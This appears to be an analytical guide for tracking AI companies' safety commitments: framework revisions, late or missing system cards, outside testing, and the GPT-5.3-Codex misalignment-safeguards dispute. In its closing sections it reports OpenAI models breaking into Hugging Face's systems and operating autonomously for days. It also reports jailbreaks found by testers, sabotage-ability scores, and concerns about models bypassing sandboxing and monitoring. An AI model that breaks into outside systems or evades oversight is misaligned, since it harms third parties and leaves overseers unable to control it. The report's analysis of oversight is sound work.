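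*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman's comparison of the two versions, quotes the old clause, in which OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" with no safeguards in place. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes new categories, thresholds and reports at some length but does not mention this change. However, OpenAI wrote that the improvements "include" these items, so it did not claim the list was complete.

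OpenAI also left out a change to outside auditing. It had previously promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its scorecard results. In the new version, outsiders assess a model when OpenAI decides a release warrants it. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest" because he thought OpenAI had ignored the old promise. He thought it had also ignored the promise about fine-tuned models.

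If he is right, the revision made the policy match what OpenAI was already doing. A tracker should then make two entries, one for the promise OpenAI failed to keep while it was in force and one for its removal. If trackers recorded only the removal, a company could keep a broken promise off its record by deleting it.

OpenAI announced some other deletions. It moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would address it through measures including rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also renamed the scorecard a "Capabilities Report". A comparison would mark the old scorecard promise as deleted, but much of it remains in different wording, since OpenAI still promises to publish test results for each category when it makes a major release.

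Press reports can make a change look larger than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model with more than a medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. But the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model that started out as high-risk if safeguards brought its score down to medium. In the new version, "High" describes what a model can do before safeguards. The more important change is that OpenAI replaced a fixed limit with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

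Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In its announcement, OpenAI made the narrower statement that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public statement is the part outsiders can check, so a tracker should list it separately.

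### Weaker wording without an explanation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), is the most systematic comparison of this kind. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were grading them, so the researchers could score both versions against the same criteria. They found that both companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. The table lists some of the changes.

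| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | Would notify "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | Commits to testing by external teams | May give external teams unredacted copies of its publications |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
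| Google DeepMind: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who oversees decisions | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

The clearest changes are those from "will" or "would" to "may." Under the old wording, outsiders could in principle show that xAI had broken its commitment by not notifying the police about a threat. The new wording says only that xAI may notify them, so not doing so would no longer break the commitment.

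Other changes are harder to judge. Google DeepMind may have stopped naming its councils because it was reorganising them, and a threshold based on doubling the rate of progress may have been impossible to measure. Stelling and colleagues accept that companies sometimes learn that a commitment was badly designed, and that a company can shorten its public document while improving its internal practices. But they complain that outsiders can't tell these cases from a real retreat unless there is a log of changes and the reasons for them.

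xAI and Google DeepMind had both promised in the Seoul commitments to explain such changes publicly. If Stelling and colleagues are right that neither company gave a clear justification, a tracker can list the missing explanation as a possible breach, whatever the reasons for the new wording.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's policy page lists each version with the date it took effect and usually a short summary of the changes. For some versions, Anthropic also provides a redline, a copy of the new text with the edits marked. As of April 2026, it had provided redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2, all fairly small revisions, but not for version 2.0 or 3.0. Trackers therefore have to compare the texts themselves for the largest changes.

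The log is still very useful because it includes the company's reasons for changes, which a comparison of versions can't show. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic doubled the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six. The policy text alone shows only a looser requirement. In the log, Anthropic admits that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and says it extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A tracker can accept that reason and still record that the requirement was loosened.

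Version 3.1 corrects an ambiguous threshold. Anthropic had defined it as AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI abilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic reworded it to make clear that it meant faster progress in AI abilities.

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to the security standard meant to stop people stealing the weights of its more capable models. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Later that month, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have narrowed the standard to one it could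 meet, but doesn't prove it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Version 2.2 (2025) was still a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

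Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove it was high. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models against the most capable state hackers.

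These are serious reasons, and Stelling and colleagues cite the rewrite as an example of a company explaining a change properly. But Anthropic does not use the word "pause" in the announcement, so readers who want to know what happened to its promise to stop have to compare the versions or look elsewhere. Although Anthropic explained its decision, the tracker should still record that it withdrew the promise and put its reasons beside the entry.

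Anthropic has continued to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 3.2 strengthened the policy by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. With so many versions, a tracker needs to save each one and note the dates when it applied.

### Separate documents for the law

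SB 53 has complicated comparison because trackers now have two documents to watch for each company. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the thinner document that Gallagher criticised, in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It also has a voluntary policy, which it says describes what it believes best practice should be.

Although narrower in other ways, the compliance document covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are not among the voluntary policy's current thresholds. Keeping the two documents separate also affects what Anthropic has to explain. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic chose to give its reasons when it rewrote its voluntary policy two months later, but SB 53 did not require it to.

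OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new document covers several risks, including harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. A tracker who compared only versions of the Preparedness Framework would miss this addition.

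### OpenAI's 2026 rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting it. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, appeared to have reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

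OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons: the risks of developing and testing models inside the company were growing, and OpenAI wanted an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It also described rules it had already introduced. For example, it now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain level of ability use tools during tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

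OpenAI set out these rules in a blog post, not in version 2 of the framework, so a tracker checking the rewrite should compare it with both documents. Comparing it with version 2 alone would miss any rule that OpenAI announced in August and then left out of the new framework.

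## Finding documents that are late or missing

Trackers can only compare versions of documents that a company has published. They also need to notice when a company hasn't published something it promised. If a company promises a document by a certain date, or with every major model, a tracker knows what to look for and roughly when. The check takes six steps:

1. Take the due date from the text of the promise.
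2. Find the release date, meaning the first day people outside the company could use the model.
3. Decide whether the promise covers that release.
4. Search for the document.
5. If it isn't there, ask the company.
6. Log the delay in days.

Press reports are a poor source for working out when a document was due. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, but TIME dates it to February 2024, and *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) dates it to February 2025. The Seoul commitments set the next summit as their deadline, so misdating the Seoul summit can lead a tracker to the wrong deadline.

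A tracker should search beyond the launch announcement. Google, for example, lists its model cards on the Google DeepMind website. Even a careful search can miss a file, so the tracker should log a missing document as "not found on 9 April" rather than "does not exist", and save a capture of the page from that day.

### xAI's missed deadline

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an eight-page draft of its safety framework. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", according to the TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. xAI gave itself three months to produce a final version. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) gives the deadline as 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that the deadline had passed without a final version, and TechCrunch reported it on 13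 May.

xAI (2025) dated the finished *Risk Management Framework* 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. A tracker should confirm such a date with captures, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o scorecard.

Gallagher counts the same document as six months late because she measures from the Seoul deadline in February, which was 191 days earlier. The February draft is hard to accept as a framework that met that deadline, because it applied to none of xAI's existing models and Gallagher describes it as mostly placeholders. The tracker can log both delays, as long as it records which promise each one refers to.

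### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the model still had no model card. A week earlier, a Google spokesperson had told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME reports that it had eight pages and only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The log therefore needs two figures, 22 days for the card and 34 for the detailed results. The second matters more because, under the White House commitments, these reports should include the company's safety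 evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

It is less clear whether Google broke a promise. It had promised the White House reports on its major public releases, and had promised in Seoul to report publicly on what its models can do, but neither text gives a due date. Most people would expect a safety report to be available when they start using the model, and Google could have written "within two months" if it meant that. A strict reading would let Google keep both promises by publishing a month or even a year late, but then a company could never break them.

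Some leeway may be reasonable, since a same-day deadline could push a company to rush its tests. A tracker can allow for this by reporting the delay, stating that it counts from release day, and using the word "violation" only when a promise had a clear deadline.

Google took much longer to say who outside the company had tested the model. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had done so, Google did not answer. Its 28 April document mentioned "third-party external testers" but named none. In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them. It said that three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received the model, and that the institute had also received it, but only after the release.

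The institute's tests therefore can't have influenced Google's decision to release the model. The Seoul commitments don't require government testing before release, so this alone is not a breach. They do require companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google named the testers 157 days after the release, and only in reply to a journalist, which is a better ground for complaint than the late card. Google didn't say when the private groups received the model, so a tracker should leave that entry blank. Some critics concluded that no outsider had tested the model before release, which may be true but can't be confirmed from what Google disclosed.

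### "Experimental", "preview" and "not a frontier model"

Google explained the missing card by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google makes limited releases like this to collect feedback, and publishes a model card when the production version launches. But days earlier, Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. A tracker can avoid arguing about the label by recording who could use the model and from what date.

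By May, Google was calling the model a "preview". In the updated model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability. Google decides when a model is generally available, so it also decides when the report is due.

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025 but didn't publish its system card until 22 days later, according to TIME. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card and didn't plan to write one. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's explanation: "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model".

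The company's claim that GPT-4.1 was out of scope may be fair under the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than earlier ones. It depends on whether GPT-4.1 was weaker overall than the models already available, which a tracker can check against published test scores. The entry should be "no card; company says out of scope", with the scores beside it.

The "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models are harder to classify. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe spending $6,000 to run a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, when they had meant to use the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were noticeably higher, and when they looked for safety results to compare them with, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card. GPT-5.4 Pro didn't have one either. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 with a card for GPT-5.4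 Thinking only.

The post at first treated Pro as a separate model. Readers pointed out that it was probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs it several times and picks the best answer, and that OpenAI had released Pro versions without system cards since o3-pro. One commenter took OpenAI's view to be that if the underlying model is safe to release, so is anything built on top of it. The corrected post kept its recommendations because OpenAI charges far more for Pro and lists it separately for developers.

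OpenAI's own conduct partly supports them. It did run biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because, according to the system card, the extra computing power could raise scores and the model was already close to a threshold. That suggests a workable rule for trackers is to expect separate results for a Pro version when the underlying model is near a threshold.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A similar dispute arose over Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini models use more computing power on a hard problem. Google updated it on 12 February 2026. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google made the update available to subscribers to its Ultra plan and to selected researchers and businesses, but published no safety results with it.

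Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version then in force, required a further risk assessment when a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

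A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind this model had first appeared in Deep Think the week before (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below Google's early-warning alert thresholds in every area except cyberattacks, where it had passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level above it.

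The Midas Project infers from these documented facts that the updated Deep Think was running on "an entirely new model", and that for seven days people were using a frontier model Google had not announced. Google's remark about the core intelligence is good evidence that Deep Think was already using what became Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026). But "entirely new" is an overstatement, because Google states in the card that it based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and refers readers to the older card for the architecture and training data.

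Google's rule covered new versions of existing models as well as new models, so whether the model was new matters less than whether its performance had risen materially. An earlier preview of Deep Think had already scored 45.1%, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025), so the comparison with 31.1% exaggerates the rise. Even so, going from 45.1% to 84.6% in about three months is a material increase in the ordinary sense.

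Google had also treated Deep Think as needing separate checks before. It published *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for an earlier version. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* (2025) noted that when Google launched Gemini 3, it held Deep Think back for more safety testing.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that a model's abilities now depend on how much computing power people use to run it, so anyone willing to pay could already build a system more capable than Deep Think. He thought companies should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing power when they first release it. Mowshowitz replied that this would require testing Gemini 3 Pro with such a system from the start, and that Google's system needed its own tests if it was better than what outsiders could build. Brown also assumed that Deep Think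 still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which it apparently did not.

Google says it tested Deep Think, and the evidence doesn't show otherwise. The results in the later card are consistent with Google's statement, although the card doesn't give the test dates. Google didn't promise in its framework to publish such results. It said only that it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to the public.

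Companies agreed to publish reports under the White House and Seoul commitments. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also required them to publish a report by the day they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the updated Deep Think was either of these, Google's report was seven days late.

Two months later, Google changed the rule. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new model version needs a full assessment only if its performance has risen materially and Google believes the rise could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition was only an explanation for the rule in the previous framework. Outsiders can't check whether it is met, because it depends on what Google believes. In its list of changes, Google mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

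### What a late report proves

A late or missing report may mean the company broke a promise to publish, but it doesn't show that the company skipped the tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had skipped safety testing and said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI did not reply when Nolan asked whether a card existed or was coming.

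Hendrycks was in a position to know, but he was also advising xAI, and outsiders could not judge the quality of the tests without results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. The tracker's entry for that July should therefore be "no report found; adviser says tests were run".

A long delay in publishing a report is weak evidence that the company finished its tests late, because writing and approving the report also takes time. But until the report is published, outsiders can't check the company's safety decisions, even though people are already using the model.

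### The record in late 2026

The largest companies have published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but some smaller signatories have been much slower. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still listed six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Legal deadlines seem to have helped. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI had earlier missed its own deadline by 102 days. Its next framework (xAI, 2025), written to comply with SB 53, is dated 30 December, two days before the law took effect.

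Reports on individual products are less complete. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) says that researchers who compiled an index of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, found only four with their own system card. These gaps and the disputes over individual releases don't show how often reports are late, because trackers and journalists rarely write about reports that arrive on time.

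In the most serious recent allegation, the Midas Project said in September 2026 that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the complaint on 14 September. To settle it, a tracker would need to check the exact wording of OpenAI's commitment to see whether the assessments were due at release and whether a section of a system card could count as one. If they were due at release and OpenAI had published nothing that qualified, it may have broken the law as well as its promise.

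## Matching what a company reports against its own policy

Once a company has published a system card, a tracker can compare it with the company's safety framework. Most frameworks consist of if-then rules, so the comparison starts with the company's own classification of the model:

1. Take the classification from the system card, such as "High" in cybersecurity.
2. Find the rule for that classification in the version of the framework in force on the day of release.
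3. List everything the rule requires, including anything in the appendices it refers to.
4. Look for each item in the system card.
5. Mark each item as shown, stated without evidence, absent or contradicted.

The tracker marks an item "shown" if the company describes what it did and gives results that a reader can judge, and "stated without evidence" if the company only says that it did something. An item is "absent" if the tracker found nothing about it in the card, and "contradicted" if the company wrote something incompatible with having met the requirement.

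Only a contradiction comes close to showing a breach, because a company may do something and leave it out of the card. But an omission can itself be a problem when the policy requires disclosure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing information about the safeguards on any model beyond a High threshold, although it may summarise or redact the details.

Sometimes the evidence is in an older document. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers biological risks by stating that the company is applying the safeguards it uses for its other models at the same level. A tracker should check the earlier cards for the evidence before choosing a mark.

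### Outside testing in 2024 and 2026

Stein-Perlman made an early comparison of this kind in May 2024. He looked only at whether external evaluators tested models for dangerous abilities before release, and compared what three companies had said about this with what they had reported doing.

| Company | What it had said | What it had reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent third parties will audit its scorecard results | METR tested GPT-4 in early 2023; nothing since |
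| Anthropic | Mentions external audits among its early ideas for a later safety level | METR tested Claude 2 in the first half of 2023; nothing since |
| Google DeepMind | Will explore how to involve independent third parties | Outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute, tested two Gemini models |

Google DeepMind had done the most on outside testing, although it had promised very little. OpenAI had made the firmest promise, but Stein-Perlman found no current outside testing there. In February 2023, OpenAI also wrote that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it would say more later that year. As far as he knew, it never did, except to mention METR's work on GPT-4.

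The comparison also suggested that METR had received no special access to the companies' models since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety thought it regularly tested them before release.

Google DeepMind's record looks less impressive given the testers' limited access. It gave them models with safety training, and in one case safety filters as well, and did not let them fine-tune the models. If testers find nothing dangerous under those conditions, the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused to help. Stein-Perlman wanted testers to have somewhat deeper access than users, because their failure to get dangerous help would then be better evidence that users would fail too.

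He also distinguished external evaluation from external red-teaming. The companies had promised the White House that they would do external red-teaming, and all three said they had. By his rough estimate, each expert in a red-teaming exercise spends about ten hours trying to make the model misbehave. Evaluators run standard tests that they may have spent 10,000 hours developing. So a company could keep its White House promise without doing any of the auditing that OpenAI had promised in its framework.

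By 2026 OpenAI was reporting far more outside testing. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it describes work by four groups:

- Irregular, a security company, tested the model's hacking ability. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, but solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios.
- Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage. It scored 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage ability, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2.
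- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested its hacking ability and used it to find new bugs in software.
- The UK's AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards. In about ten hours, the institute found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safeguards, which worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when the testers could try each one up to 200 times.

Some of these results are unflattering, which suggests that OpenAI did not select only the favorable ones. Readers still get the findings in OpenAI's words, however. OpenAI's descriptions of the testers' access don't mention fine-tuning.

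OpenAI did all this after weakening its promise on outside testing in version 2 of its framework. Under that version, it could publish a future system card with no outside tests and still comply.

The four groups tested the model and its safeguards but did not check whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. She also points out that no independent body can settle a dispute about a framework before a company releases a model, and GPT-5.3-Codex soon led to such a dispute.

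### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company did so as a precaution. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the required level on all three of the company's hacking tests, including 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

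The framework in force was version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It has four requirements for a model that is High in cybersecurity.

| Requirement | What OpenAI reports in the card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | Lists types of control, such as limits on access and monitoring, without test results | Stated without evidence |
| Safeguards against misuse by customers | Describes training, automatic monitoring and action against accounts, with test results | Shown |
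| Safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use | Describes monitoring that it says would not be adequate | Contradicted, if the requirement applied |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | Describes a scheme giving trusted defenders access, and free security tools for some open-source projects | Shown |

The misuse safeguards count as "shown" because OpenAI gives results that readers can dispute, whether or not those results are good. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would work on all six of OpenAI's sample requests, and they found six such jailbreaks. OpenAI decided that these were no reason to delay the release, partly because it had other layers of protection.

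In the security passage, OpenAI writes about protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a different product it described in a system card the previous July. It seems to have reused an old passage. A tracker should be reluctant to treat the passage as evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, though the mismatch doesn't mean OpenAI's security was poor.

### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

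A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the instruction in OpenAI's framework is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment". The requirement therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, although the dispute began when OpenAI released it to customers.

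OpenAI was certainly using GPT‑5.3‑Codex internally, since its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as "instrumental in creating itself". The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI's published defence did not depend on that term.

The closest thing to a misalignment safeguard in the card is a system that monitored OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it could flag harmful actions but not block them as they happened. OpenAI wrote that the system therefore did not protect against harm "in the way that would be adequate" for a formal report on internal safeguards.

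In a note in the same part of the card, OpenAI explained why it thought the framework did not require more. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a model at this level. It had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

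OpenAI said it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It also admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through the command line.

Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that the High rating had triggered the requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before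 the release.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The group is a committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, investigated and reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and added that OpenAI would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework, because it couldn't rule out that the model had long-range autonomy.

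### Testing each reading against the text

OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous has more support than these critics allow. Stein-Perlman, a frequent critic of OpenAI with no reason to invent an excuse for it, read the framework when it came out in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but added in a note that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear".

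The confusion comes from the layout. The framework has a table row for each threshold, with one column describing the risk and another listing the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column. There, OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy might undermine the company's control of every other risk if it could bypass measures such as sandboxing and monitoring. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

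OpenAI can fairly argue that the columns belong together. The safeguards column's heading includes the words "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row of a model escaping control involves long-range autonomy. If the model lacks that autonomy, the safeguards have no such risk to reduce.

But the safeguards column already limits this requirement to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted a second condition, that was the obvious place for it. The risk column explains why OpenAI worries about these models, and the reason for a rule is not usually a condition for applying it.

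Another part of the framework covers long-range autonomy directly. If a model has this ability and is High in any category, a "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. The cybersecurity row mostly repeats this on OpenAI's reading, while on the Midas Project's reading it adds that hacking ability alone is enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the row still adds something on its reading, because it makes a potential response definite.

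The appendix is the strongest evidence against OpenAI. It lists several claims the company can use to show it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the appendix suggests tests for long-range autonomy as evidence. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the framework's requirement. If the requirement applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, no model could meet it this way, and OpenAI would have had no reason to include the option.

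The two readings differ mainly in who has to prove what. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy or find another way to control the risk, while OpenAI held that it had no duty until the model demonstrated that autonomy. Without a robust test, OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked this autonomy and was less likely to notice if the model had it.

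OpenAI was more cautious about hacking, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. The framework does not explicitly require the same approach to autonomy. But OpenAI also writes there that it regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, which fits Mowshowitz's argument better than OpenAI's own.

The card's evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the results of the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. But Irregular found that the model often gave up or asked for hints, against instructions, and had to be restarted.

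The definitions also overlap. A model can count as High in cybersecurity if it automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, and the framework lists a cyberattack without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate such operations, so it is hard to see how the company could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

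The Midas Project has the better reading, and OpenAI probably did not meet the requirement as written. That doesn't mean the model was misaligned, and OpenAI said its monitoring suggested it was not, although it gave no figures. A tracker should mark the safeguards "contradicted" and put OpenAI's reading beside the mark. On OpenAI's reading, the tracker would need to check the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That claim is "stated without evidence" because OpenAI named one of its substitute tests in the card but reported no score for it.

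OpenAI could have avoided much of this by revising the framework before it released the model. Instead, it put its interpretation in a system card and said it would clarify the wording in future versions. Version 2 was still in force six months later, when OpenAI announced a broader rewrite.

### What California has done

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The legal action that followed arose instead from the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models.

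In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the allegedly misleading statements as deceptive safety claims.

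Like the suit, the Midas Project's complaint alleged that safeguards were missing during OpenAI's own use of a model. There is no known ruling on whether the framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, so a tracker should list the SB 53 question as unresolved for now.

The break-in made OpenAI's February defence much harder to use for later models. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reportedly operated on their own for days. They therefore seem to have met both conditions OpenAI had set out in the earlier card. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (2026), Johnston recalls OpenAI's earlier answer and asks "where are the safeguards now". His question is fair, but the models' behaviour in July is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

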